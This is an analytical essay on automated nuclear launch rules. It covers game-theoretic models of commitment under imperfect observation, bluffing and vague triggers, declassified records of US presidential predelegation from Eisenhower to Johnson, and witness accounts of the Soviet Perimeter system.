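| **State has a rule** | −1, 0 | −101, −15 |
| **State has no rule** | 0, 0 | −100, 5 |

If the adversary can see perfectly whether the state has a rule, the state adopts one. The adversary then holds back, and the state loses 1 instead of the 100 it would lose without a rule.

Now suppose the adversary relies on spies who are right 99 percent of the time. If it is certain that the state has adopted the rule, it will dismiss any report to the contrary as a rare mistake and hold back. The state could then save 1 by secretly not adopting it, so the adversary's certainty would be misplaced. But if the adversary is certain that there is no rule, it will dismiss reports of one and attack. Adopting one would then only leave the state worse off by another 1. This bad outcome is stable because neither side can do better by changing its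 behavior alone.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, proved the general result behind this example, that the advantage of committing first disappears if what the other player observes is even slightly noisy. The proof covers cases in which each player settles on one definite action.

The economist Michael Katz examined a related problem in his 1991 work on unobservable contracts. A company might hire an aggressive manager and promise a bonus for undercutting competitors. Competitors who can read the contract may give way. If the contract is secret, the company can write one that suits its own interests, so in the basic case competitors have no reason to assume the manager is bound to fight. Secret predelegation has the same weakness. A president can hint that generals have orders to retaliate, but the adversary can't read the orders or tell whether the president has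 withdrawn them.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which players randomize, and that when the noise is small, its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation. In the nuclear example, the state adopts the rule with a probability of about 97 percent. The adversary never attacks when its spies report a rule, and attacks about 1 percent of the time when they report none. That small risk of attack makes the rule just worth adopting, and the 3 percent chance that there is no rule gives the adversary a reason to listen to its spies. On average the state loses 1.01, almost the same as with perfect observation.

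Both outcomes are consistent with the theory, so *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested a game of this kind on students in Berlin, with small cash payments. When the signal was 99 percent accurate, 13 of the 20 first movers committed themselves in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With a 90 percent accurate signal, the number rose from 7 to 14. Many first movers therefore committed themselves despite a good deal of noise, contrary to Bagwell's prediction. But the students learned the result of each round before playing the next, and governments can't practise nuclear war in this way.

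Gathering intelligence also costs money. Morgan and Vardy's *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) found that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover can make a commitment as useless as one that can't be seen. An adversary who is already sure what the first mover has done won't pay to check, which gives the first mover a reason to cheat. But Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024) found that when the second mover in a contest can pay for a more precise signal, there is an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value.

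The worst outcome in the nuclear game also depends on the assumption that retaliation is worth nothing to the state. Suppose its leaders valued retaliation at 5, because they wanted revenge or hoped to destroy the attacker's remaining weapons. If they expected an attack, they would then adopt the rule even in secret, since doing so lowers their payoff by only 1. The adversary could no longer safely assume that there was no rule. Evidence that leaders want a rule for their own reasons may therefore persuade an adversary more than a declaration addressed to the adversary.

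### Bluffing and proof

The state in the game does best if it has no rule but the adversary believes it has one, because it then avoids the attack without risking a false launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, see this incentive as a serious obstacle to any claim of automation. The temptation to make such claims falsely grows as they become more useful.

A state could convince an adversary of its rule by showing it the system, but Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the source code in case the enemy finds a weakness. Schelling described the same dilemma decades earlier. To prove that a weapon can overcome an enemy's defenses, a country may have to reveal details that help the enemy improve them. A threshold rule has the same problem, since an attacker who learns that it requires silence on three emergency channels can try to keep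 one of them working. Even sharing the source code would not prove much, since the state could run a different program after the inspectors left.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several kinds of weaker evidence. A test could show that the technology works, which recent progress in AI already makes easier to believe. A public statement puts the leader's reputation at risk, and they cite research finding that this has some effect even in autocracies. Private statements may help too. The adversary can also check the claim against its own intelligence from human sources or intercepted communications.

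Circumstances also affect whether others believe a state's claim about its launch rule. A government that is losing a war might plausibly accept a risk that it would never accept in a minor dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim is also more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his own military. A leader who is caught lying will find it harder to make the next such threat credible, while one who told the truth may find it easier. The loss of credibility may not discourage lying by a leader who expects to lose power, or his life, if the present threat fails.

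Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the adversary doesn't have to be fully convinced. The game shows how much belief is enough. If the adversary puts the chance that the rule exists at q, it expects to gain

5 × (1 − q) − 15 × q

from attacking. This falls to zero when q is 0.25, so an adversary who thinks the claim is probably false will still hold back if it sees at least slightly more than a one-in-four chance that it is true. A tiny chance wouldn't be enough here, and an adversary with more to gain would need more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments can't show how much belief a real claim would earn, because the scenario stated that Western intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on.

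A claim that is only partly believed can also protect governments that are bluffing. If one in three governments that claim to have a rule really has one, the adversary in this example will attack none of them. If more governments bluff and the proportion falls to one in five, the claim no longer protects anyone, including governments that really have a rule.

### Precise and vague triggers

A government that announces a rule also has to decide how much of the trigger to reveal. If it reveals a precise trigger, the adversary knows exactly what to avoid, and the government would find it more embarrassing to back down because everyone can see when the adversary has crossed the line. But the adversary also knows what it can get away with, such as setting off four bombs if Kahn's machine fires after five.

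Schelling's example of a driver who threatens a hitchhiker by speeding illustrates the problem. Suppose the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty. The driver would have no reason to reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it. The driver can threaten the hitchhiker only if, at some speeds, a crash is possible but not certain.

Uncertainty about the trigger can have a similar effect. Suppose an adversary can take up to ten steps of increasing aggression, each worth 1, and a nuclear launch would cost it 90. If it knows the launch comes at the fifth step, it takes four steps and gains 4. If the launch could come at any of the ten steps with equal probability, even one step has an expected value of −8.1, so the adversary does nothing. But this works only if the adversary believes that a launch could come at the first step. If it decides that no sane government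 would launch before the fifth, it will again plan to take four steps, and it may set off a launch at the second.

Vague wording also makes it easier to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz compare it to the deliberate ambiguity of American policy on defending Taiwan, which creates uncertainty while reducing the damage to a leader's reputation if he does nothing. A computer needs exact launch conditions, but the government can keep them secret and publish only a general warning. A commander who receives vague instructions has to interpret them, perhaps with no way to ask what they mean.

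Kahn used another imaginary device, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine," to show where extreme precision could lead. The United States would write a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing every forbidden act in detail, and a computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code first. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine.

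### The commitment trap

A threat can make the act it is meant to prevent less likely and still increase the chance of nuclear war. Scott Sagan called this the "commitment trap" in a 2000 article about hints by the United States that it might answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. If such an attack happened anyway, a president who had made the threat might feel forced to follow through to protect the country's reputation.

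Suppose that without a threat there is a 10 percent chance of a chemical attack, and a 5 percent chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 0.5 percent. A public threat reduces the chance of attack to 4 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 50 percent, because failing to respond would now damage the president's credibility. The chance of nuclear use therefore rises to 2 percent. If a machine were certain to respond and the chance of attack stayed at 4 percent, the chance of nuclear use would be 4 percent.

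One reply is that the threat works because of the pressure to follow through. Fearon recommends tying hands despite the greater risk of war. The reply succeeds if the threat deters well enough. In this example, to avoid raising the chance of nuclear use, the public threat would have to cut the chance of attack to 1 percent, and the automated version to half of 1 percent.

Reiter's work suggests another reply, that leaders usually leave themselves a way out. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that allows members to stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. In 1964 President Johnson believed that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam, which Reiter treats as an exception. It was a very damaging exception, and a leader who feels bound can be drawn into a war whatever the treaty says. Vague threats may offer a similar way out,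 although the American policy that Sagan criticized was deliberately vague.

These escapes depend on a leader who can still decide. Automated launch removes that person unless the builders include an override, and an adversary who knows about the override has less reason to believe the threat. The trap is much more dangerous for a rule triggered by a conventional or cyber attack than for one that responds only to nuclear explosions on national territory, because by then a nuclear war has probably already begun. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might make nuclear threats against conventional or cyber attacks more credible, so the rules that gain most from automation may also be the most likely to turn a smaller conflict into a nuclear war.

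## Declassified records: how US presidents delegated nuclear use

From the late 1950s, a few senior American commanders held written permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to ask the president or made him impossible to reach. The government released the first records of this permission only in 1998 and still withholds many passages. A rule that the adversary can't see may fail to deter, so the records are relevant to the rule's purpose as well as to how carefully officials wrote it.

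Presidential control of nuclear weapons came before delegation. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that after the bombing of Nagasaki the military planned to use a third bomb on August 19, 1945, and that President Truman told commanders not to use another without his explicit approval. The arsenal then grew quickly, reaching 720 bombs in Truman's last year in office, according to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). William Burr directs the nuclear documentation project at the National Security Archive, the private research institute whose requests and appeals led to the release of most of the predelegation papers.

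### How Eisenhower's rule was made

The first delegation was for air defense. Antiaircraft weapons of the 1950s often missed fast, high-flying bombers, and a nuclear warhead's bigger explosion made up for poor aim. In February 1955 a panel of scientists advised President Eisenhower to give the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" against bombers. The panel argued that all the air-defense warheads together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon (National Security Archive, *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*, 2010). The basic national security policy of March 1956 left any advance authorization to the president (reproduced in Wellerstein, *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, 2020). Eisenhower approved advance authorization for air defense on April 18.

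Officials were already working on a broader version. A National Security Archive list of the papers shows drafts and comments from the State Department's planning staff, the defense secretary and the National Security Council staff. One February 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb as *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft), limited commanders to the necessary size and number of weapons and the necessary military targets, and told them to report any use to the president immediately.

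Eisenhower approved the broader authorization on May 22, 1957. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, wrote that it added defense against attack from the sea, defense of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. He noted that the authorization would take effect only after the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them, and the president approved them.

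That took about two more years. In June 1958 the two departments brought their disagreements to Eisenhower. The State Department saw a great political advantage in the president keeping control, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles didn't press the point and worried more about allies. According to Burr (2001), Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He also had the departments add a requirement that commanders defending forces abroad respect any agreement with the host country.

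Lay found loose wording in the next draft, which let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. He asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. The draft also allowed nuclear strikes on all parts of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet territory. Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons, this kind of defense could amount to retaliation.

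On September 10, 1958, Gordon Gray, the president's special assistant for national security, took the draft to Eisenhower in Newport and went over it with him for an hour and a half. Gray's notes, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, show that the president himself changed the conditions for nuclear use. The draft counted a submarine trying to enter an American harbor underwater as an example of an attack. Eisenhower emphatically rejected this example, comparing the act to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea, and said the navy had other ways to deal with a submarine. He also refused to allow an attack on forces abroad to trigger a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union unless the continental United States was attacked or threatened.

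He was most worried about false information. He recalled Orson Welles's radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had taken for news, and would not accept the retaliation paragraph until it gave commanders a way to authenticate a report of an attack. He also asked that the general trigger include the word "clearly", so that commanders could act only when the urgency clearly ruled out a decision by the president.

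Eisenhower still had doubts in December, when officials brought him a revised version. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State* records that he asked what would happen if a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. Eisenhower also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major war. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, told him that the paper stated only principles and that each commander's instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower kept the paper to study it further.

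At the same meeting he approved a plan to disperse nuclear weapons more widely among the forces, so the weapons were spreading along with the authority to use them. He remarked that he sensed an "increasing lack of control" over the weapons. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that weapons kept far from commanders might not reach them in time.

Accounts differ on when the rule took effect. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates Eisenhower's approval to late 1959. Papers released later indicate that he approved the basic instructions early that year, subject to revisions, which continued until May 1960. The late-1959 papers are the versions the Joint Chiefs prepared for individual commanders. Before these went out, Eisenhower asked Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor,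 to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the rule.

### What the commanders were allowed to do

The recipients of delegated authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The National Security Archive (2001) reports that the defense secretary could also order retaliation if he couldn't reach the president or a successor. The 1957 authorization allowed delegation no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, and Eisenhower insisted on approving anyone at that level himself.

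*Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (National Security Archive, 1964) is the clearest short account of the triggers. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote this memo for President Johnson in September 1964. Johnson had approved an updated version of Eisenhower's rule that March.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted response |
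|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Nuclear weapons against the attackers in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
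| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort consistent with preserving his command | Nuclear weapons against the hostile forces, but not against the Soviet Union itself |

The first two triggers allowed a commander to act before anything had exploded. Bundy attributed this freedom to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a "much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces.

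The fourth trigger was the most dangerous because it did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons. In Burr's example, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet-bloc armies had invaded West Germany and overwhelmed American troops with conventional weapons. Eisenhower's drafters tried to limit this trigger with the word "major" and by requiring an "evident intention" to make the American forces militarily ineffective. A commander under attack would have had to judge the enemy's intentions, possibly while losing. He could not strike the Soviet Union itself unless the United States was also under attack, but nobody could know whether Soviet leaders would have respected the same limit.

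The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the version for Strategic Air Command, required that an attack be authenticated before a commander could retaliate, using procedures that the president had approved. Those procedures are still secret. Retaliation was to be against "the enemy identified as responsible," and the authority lasted only until someone could reach the president or his successor.

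In the released parts of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander had to try all available means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred. If he established that communication was impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States," even without evidence of explosions. Too much of the surrounding text is missing to tell whether the loss of communication alone was enough to permit retaliation.

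If a loss of communications was the trigger, it was weak evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack comes on one day in a million and always cuts every channel, while storms and broken equipment do the same on one day in 100,000. A commander who hears nothing should put the chance of an attack at only about 9 percent. The same instructions told the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, so a bomber strike could still be called off, but missiles could not have been recalled after launch.

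Later wording seems to have been stricter. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the 1964 retaliation rule applied only if the president and his successors could not be reached and someone had confirmed nuclear detonations on American territory.

### What Kennedy kept and Johnson changed

On January 19, 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the contents of the president's emergency briefcase, including a book that contained the advance authorizations. Eleven days later Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative."

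Kennedy left the rule unchanged, which Burr attributes to reluctance to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings. The rule was therefore in force during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when a commander would have been most likely to believe that war had begun.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara turned against predelegation a few months after the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 he told colleagues that it was "not in the US interest," because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve the updated instructions, now code-named Furtherance, and Johnson did so on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

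Even who counted as the president's successor was not quite settled. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes a military aide's notes from a meeting that month. If commanders couldn't reach the president, power would pass to the vice president, or to McNamara if there was no vice president. The vice presidency was vacant at the time because Johnson had become president after Kennedy's assassination, and by law the Speaker of the House, not McNamara, was next in line.

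In October 1968, three months before leaving office, Johnson made the only substantial changes recorded in the released papers. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) show Defense Secretary Clark Clifford explaining that the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. The new orders would let commanders strike only one of the two countries, and would allow a limited response if the attack was small or accidental. Commanders would respond to a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive a separate guide to American nuclear agreements with other countries. National security adviser Walt Rostow said of the old orders, "This was dangerous," and the military chiefs agreed to the change. Johnson approved it the next day.

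Burr cites a 1961 estimate by the Joint Chiefs that a full American attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Under the old orders, a Soviet attack that killed the president could have led to the deaths of 100 million people in China, even if China had no part in the attack. The main American war plan already allowed a president to leave China out, but the orders for commanders acting without a president were not changed to match for several years. Officials revised the war plan regularly, while very few people were allowed to read Furtherance.

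A conventional attack may not have led to the same full response, although Burr's summary of the 1968 record suggests it would have. Clifford listed the full response and the nuclear reply to a conventional attack as separate problems. Four years earlier, Bundy's summary had said that the reply to an assault on forces abroad could target only the hostile forces themselves. However, Bundy's summary is incomplete. It mentions only the Soviet Union as a target for retaliation, whereas Goodpaster had explained in March 1964 that the instructions covered the whole Communist bloc except Yugoslavia. The 1964 and 1968 accounts may describe different versions of the instructions, since officials exchanged papers about them from 1965 to 1967. The full text, which would settle the matter, is still secret.

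Eisenhower's instructions authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons, but Clifford's description suggests that the old orders required it. He said they "ordered" a full response, which Burr calls nearly automatic. If Clifford was speaking precisely, a commander who outlived the president would have had little legal discretion to hold back.

### How long the practice lasted

The released documents end in late 1968. Johnson's staff passed the file to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's incoming national security adviser, but the documents don't show whether Nixon changed anything. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Defense Department analyst who had worked on nuclear planning, told reporters in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed the authority with modifications. NZPA's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* reports that Ellsberg also said at the news conference that some field commanders down to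 the rank of major had held presidential authority to order a nuclear attack. That is far below the level Eisenhower approved. Either commanders had passed their authority down without permission, later rules were looser, or Ellsberg was wrong about the rank.

The main authority on the Carter and Reagan years is Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution. His research indicated that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. When the first papers came out, the Acronym Institute (1998) quoted him as believing that the practice had continued "probably to the present time," although his evidence ended with the Reagan administration. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that a White House official would not comment, while other sources said that some elements of the practice still existed.

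The air-defense part of the delegation had lapsed by then, because the United States retired its last nuclear air-defense weapons in 1986. The rest may have lapsed too. Burr notes that the Carter and Reagan administrations began elaborate plans to keep a legal successor alive, which would make predelegation less necessary. But in 2001 the Defense Department's representative apparently opposed releasing all of Eisenhower's instructions, on the grounds that some of the text related to current war plans. This is weak evidence that the delegation survived, since a target list or a communications procedure could outlive it.

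Kos and Gibbons write that only the president has the legal authority to launch nuclear weapons today. That does not rule out predelegation, because a commander would be using authority the president had delegated. Whether any commander now holds such authority is not public.

### What Moscow could have known

The air-defense rule was hardly secret. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defenses, told *U.S. News & World Report* that the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody." The Pentagon had cleared the interview. The *New York Times* repeated the point a year later and caused a stir in Washington. Soviet planners could have learned from the press that American interceptors would not wait for White House approval.

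Soviet analysts had much less evidence about delegated authority to retaliate. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater said publicly that commanders had some advance authority, and Johnson denied it. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. A Soviet analyst would have had to choose between a challenger's claim and a president's denial. Ellsberg held his news conference in 1977, and the historian David Rosenberg mentioned the instructions in a scholarly article in 1983. Official proof became public only with the National Security Archive's release in March 1998. More followed later that year when, according to the Archive, an appeals panel overruled government agencies on 81 of 96 documents on various subjects.

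The secrecy also confused people in Washington. *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, summarizes a 1969 report which held that the power to release nuclear weapons did not pass to the military chain of command. The summary adds that it was unknown who could order retaliation if the president and all seventeen successors were lost. Yet Johnson had approved the latest rules on who could do so only months earlier.

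Eisenhower probably did not mean the retaliation rule as a signal. A government that wanted to deter a decapitation strike would have let Moscow learn that killing the president would not stop retaliation. Eisenhower let only a handful of people read the rule, and the objections he heard were about allies and accidents. The rule's main purpose was to make retaliation work if deterrence failed.

The delegation may still have deterred the Soviet Union by accident. Soviet leaders knew that the United States feared a surprise attack, and they could have guessed that it had planned for the loss of Washington. In the example from the previous section, an attacker who saw slightly more than a one-in-four chance that such a rule existed would hold back. No Soviet record cited in the American collections shows what Soviet leaders believed, and Johnson's denial can only have made a rule seem less likely.

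### How commanders might have acted

Declassified files are good evidence of wording and approvals. No commander ever used the authority, so the files can't show what a general would have done with Washington destroyed and his own headquarters under attack. A few episodes do show how commanders handled less serious instructions.

After the *New York Times* story, Quarles asked why Partridge's command was still talking about predelegation a month after the Pentagon had sent an order to stop. Partridge said he had disregarded the order because its broad wording left it unclear whether it applied to him. Quarles sympathized and had the Pentagon issue a more precise one. Eisenhower had spent much of that autumn trying to remove such ambiguity from the nuclear instructions.

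In October 1962 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, put his forces on the highest alert of the Cold War. The White House had agreed to the alert, but Power, acting within his authority, decided on his own to send the orders to his units uncoded, apparently so that the Soviets would hear them. During the same crisis, senior Pentagon officials wanted to meet any bomber attack with conventional weapons, but they did not realize how completely the air-defense plans depended on nuclear ones.

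None of these men tried to start a war. But as a safeguard, Eisenhower trusted commanders to understand the rule as he did, and the record gives reasons to doubt that even well-meaning officers always would.

### Launch on warning and "decide under attack"

Launch on warning is another way to address the fear that an attack would kill the president before he could respond. Under Eisenhower's retaliation rule, a commander had to wait for an authenticated attack, whereas a president who launches on warning acts on sensor reports alone.

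By late 1962, American war plans also gave the president two preemptive options, for use if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was about to begin, and three retaliatory ones. The case for preemption rested partly on limiting damage to the United States. That case was already failing in September 1963, when General Leon Johnson told Kennedy that there was "no way" to avoid unacceptable damage if nuclear war broke out. The forces that made a quick launch possible still stayed in place. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, Blair found that the posture of high alert and quick response developed alongside predelegation and outlasted the Cold War.

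In 2019, Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed "decide under attack", a delayed, cancellable order meant to spare the president from having to make an irreversible choice within minutes. Falcone and colleagues developed the idea further.

Such an order would correct some of the faults in Furtherance. The president would know roughly what the sensors had reported and could name the country to strike, so an attack by one enemy would not automatically trigger a strike on another. The order would also exist only when there was an actual warning, whereas commanders kept Eisenhower's instructions in their safes year-round.

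Opponents' first objection is that the attacker's missiles might destroy hundreds of American missiles in their silos while the order is delayed. Enough submarines and silo-based missiles would probably survive to retaliate, so the objection is stronger for a country without submarines.

A more serious objection is that the president may be unable to get a cancellation through. The officer holding the order would then have to decide what the silence meant, much as the Atlantic commander did in 1959. The drafters could help by also requiring confirmed nuclear explosions on American territory, as the 1964 rule reportedly did. But a single explosion, perhaps from a terrorist's bomb or an accident, could still meet that condition and lead to the mistake McNamara feared in 1963.

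The delayed order would also have to reach people who could carry it out without hearing from the president again. They could misuse that authority, as under predelegation, but only in the hours after a warning, which is an improvement. Proposals to require a second official's consent to a launch address a different risk, that of a reckless president.

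## The Soviet Perimeter system: what participants and analysts report

The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with both instructions and a technical system called Perimeter. The system entered service in January 1985 and could send launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack had destroyed the government in Moscow. Most former Soviet officials who have discussed Perimeter say it was not fully automatic, although Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that would launch missiles by itself.

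The evidence about Perimeter is thinner than the number of articles suggests. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from the analyst Pavel Podvig's book on Russian forces, notes that there is almost no public information about Russian nuclear command. The chapter draws heavily on Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) says that Yarynich was also Blair's source, and he was a main witness for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that Blair interviewed several Russians and that American officials corroborated key details, so the story doesn't rest on Yarynich alone. But because these accounts share sources, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

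### Why the Soviet Union built it

Thompson attributes Perimeter to the tensions of the early 1980s. President Reagan expanded the American arsenal and announced a missile defense program, which Soviet planners took as preparation for a first strike. In December 1983 the United States began placing accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack on radar and the first explosions.

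These events may explain why the Soviet Union hurried to finish Perimeter, but they came too late to explain why the project started. The Defense Ministry ordered work on the system in 1974, and flight tests of its special rockets began in 1979. Yarynich later got the job of perfecting what West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a "troubled system".

Soviet decision-making was so centralized, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, that destroying the top leadership and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation. How much this mattered depends on what the Soviet Union planned to do under attack. The chapter calls launch on warning the main Soviet option. More recently, Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, has written that from the early 1970s Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On that view, a way to retaliate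 without the leadership in Moscow was essential rather than a backup.

The American contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officials after the Cold War, and their accounts also suggest a defensive motive. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet military models all assumed that NATO would strike first. The former officials had some reason to describe their own side as defensive, but planners who expected NATO to strike first would have wanted a system like Perimeter.

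The government also dug a command post into Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals whose rock lets radio signals through. According to a chronology Podvig reproduces from a poster about the military unit there, the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet arms production, ordered technical proposals in February 1981, and construction began under another of its decisions in January 1982. The post, formally Object 1335, was to be a backup headquarters for the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles.

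### The automatic versions

Designers at first planned something closer to Kahn's doomsday machine. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that in the original plan, the leader could activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the system would launch unless someone ordered it to stop within a set time. The description doesn't mention a check for explosions, and a broken radio link could have blocked the stop order and turned a false alarm into a nuclear war. Officials rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop it.

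Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a missile research institute, told BDM about another automatic design, which had sensors for light, radiation and shock waves in the ground. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Yarynich likewise told Thompson that the high command had turned down several fully automatic systems before 1985.

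In an internal memo of 1985, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that colleagues were neglecting a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, says the Soviet Union never built it. The memo is better evidence than the interviews because Belyakov wrote it at the time and for colleagues. It suggests that Perimeter was not fully automated, since he would hardly have asked for such a system if one already existed.

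### From activation to launch

Someone first has to activate the system. Thompson reports that it lay semi-dormant until a high official turned it on in a crisis. Podvig describes a "preliminary command" that opens the channels for a launch order, and says that leaders would normally give it only after detecting a missile attack. According to his book, only the supreme commander, the country's political leader, may give this command. Blair writes that the General Staff, the top military headquarters, activates Perimeter by sending part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow. He expected the same kind of message to go out in a real crisis, and wrote that the military held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. If he was right, generals could physically activate the system on their own, even if the rules reserved that decision for the leader.

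Once active, the system monitors for nuclear explosions. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and two of the officials BDM interviewed also mentioned light sensors. In Thompson's version the sensors detect a nuclear strike on Soviet soil, while in Blair's they detect explosions near the radio station. An accident at a missile base far from the radio station might therefore meet Thompson's condition but not Blair's. None of these witnesses says how many explosions would be needed.

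Perimeter then tests its links to the General Staff. If a link still works and between 15 minutes and an hour passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down and leaves the decision to the surviving leaders. If no link works, it passes launch authority to the people in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command. Thompson reports these details. Blair and Podvig confirm the two main conditions, explosions and lost communications. Blair also pointed out that American commanders had authority to retaliate under similar conditions.

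The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Soviet officials for his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers in a deep, globe-shaped bunker. Thompson thinks the person in charge might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old just out of the academy.

If the officers decide to launch, command rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads take off first. For 20 to 50 minutes, they broadcast launch orders and codes to the missile fields below. Surviving missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

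This last step has the best outside confirmation. Blair reported that on November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. The first, a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, relayed an order to a much larger missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The test showed that the relay worked, but radar tracks can't show whether a person or a machine gave the order.

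Automating the launch also removes a safeguard, because missile crews would have no chance to disbelieve an order from a command rocket. Podvig recounts an incident from Yarynich's book in which the rocket forces' headquarters sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognized the error.

### How much the officers decide

The witnesses agree about the rockets far more than about the decision to launch them.

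| Witness | Position | Who or what makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | The system launches all missiles automatically once activated in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, 1992 | Former adviser to the chief of the General Staff | People; the military considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous |
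| Vitaly Katayev, 1993 | Former Central Committee arms adviser | Not completely automatic; leaders had to activate it in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | People; designers produced an automatic version, but Akhromeyev rejected it |
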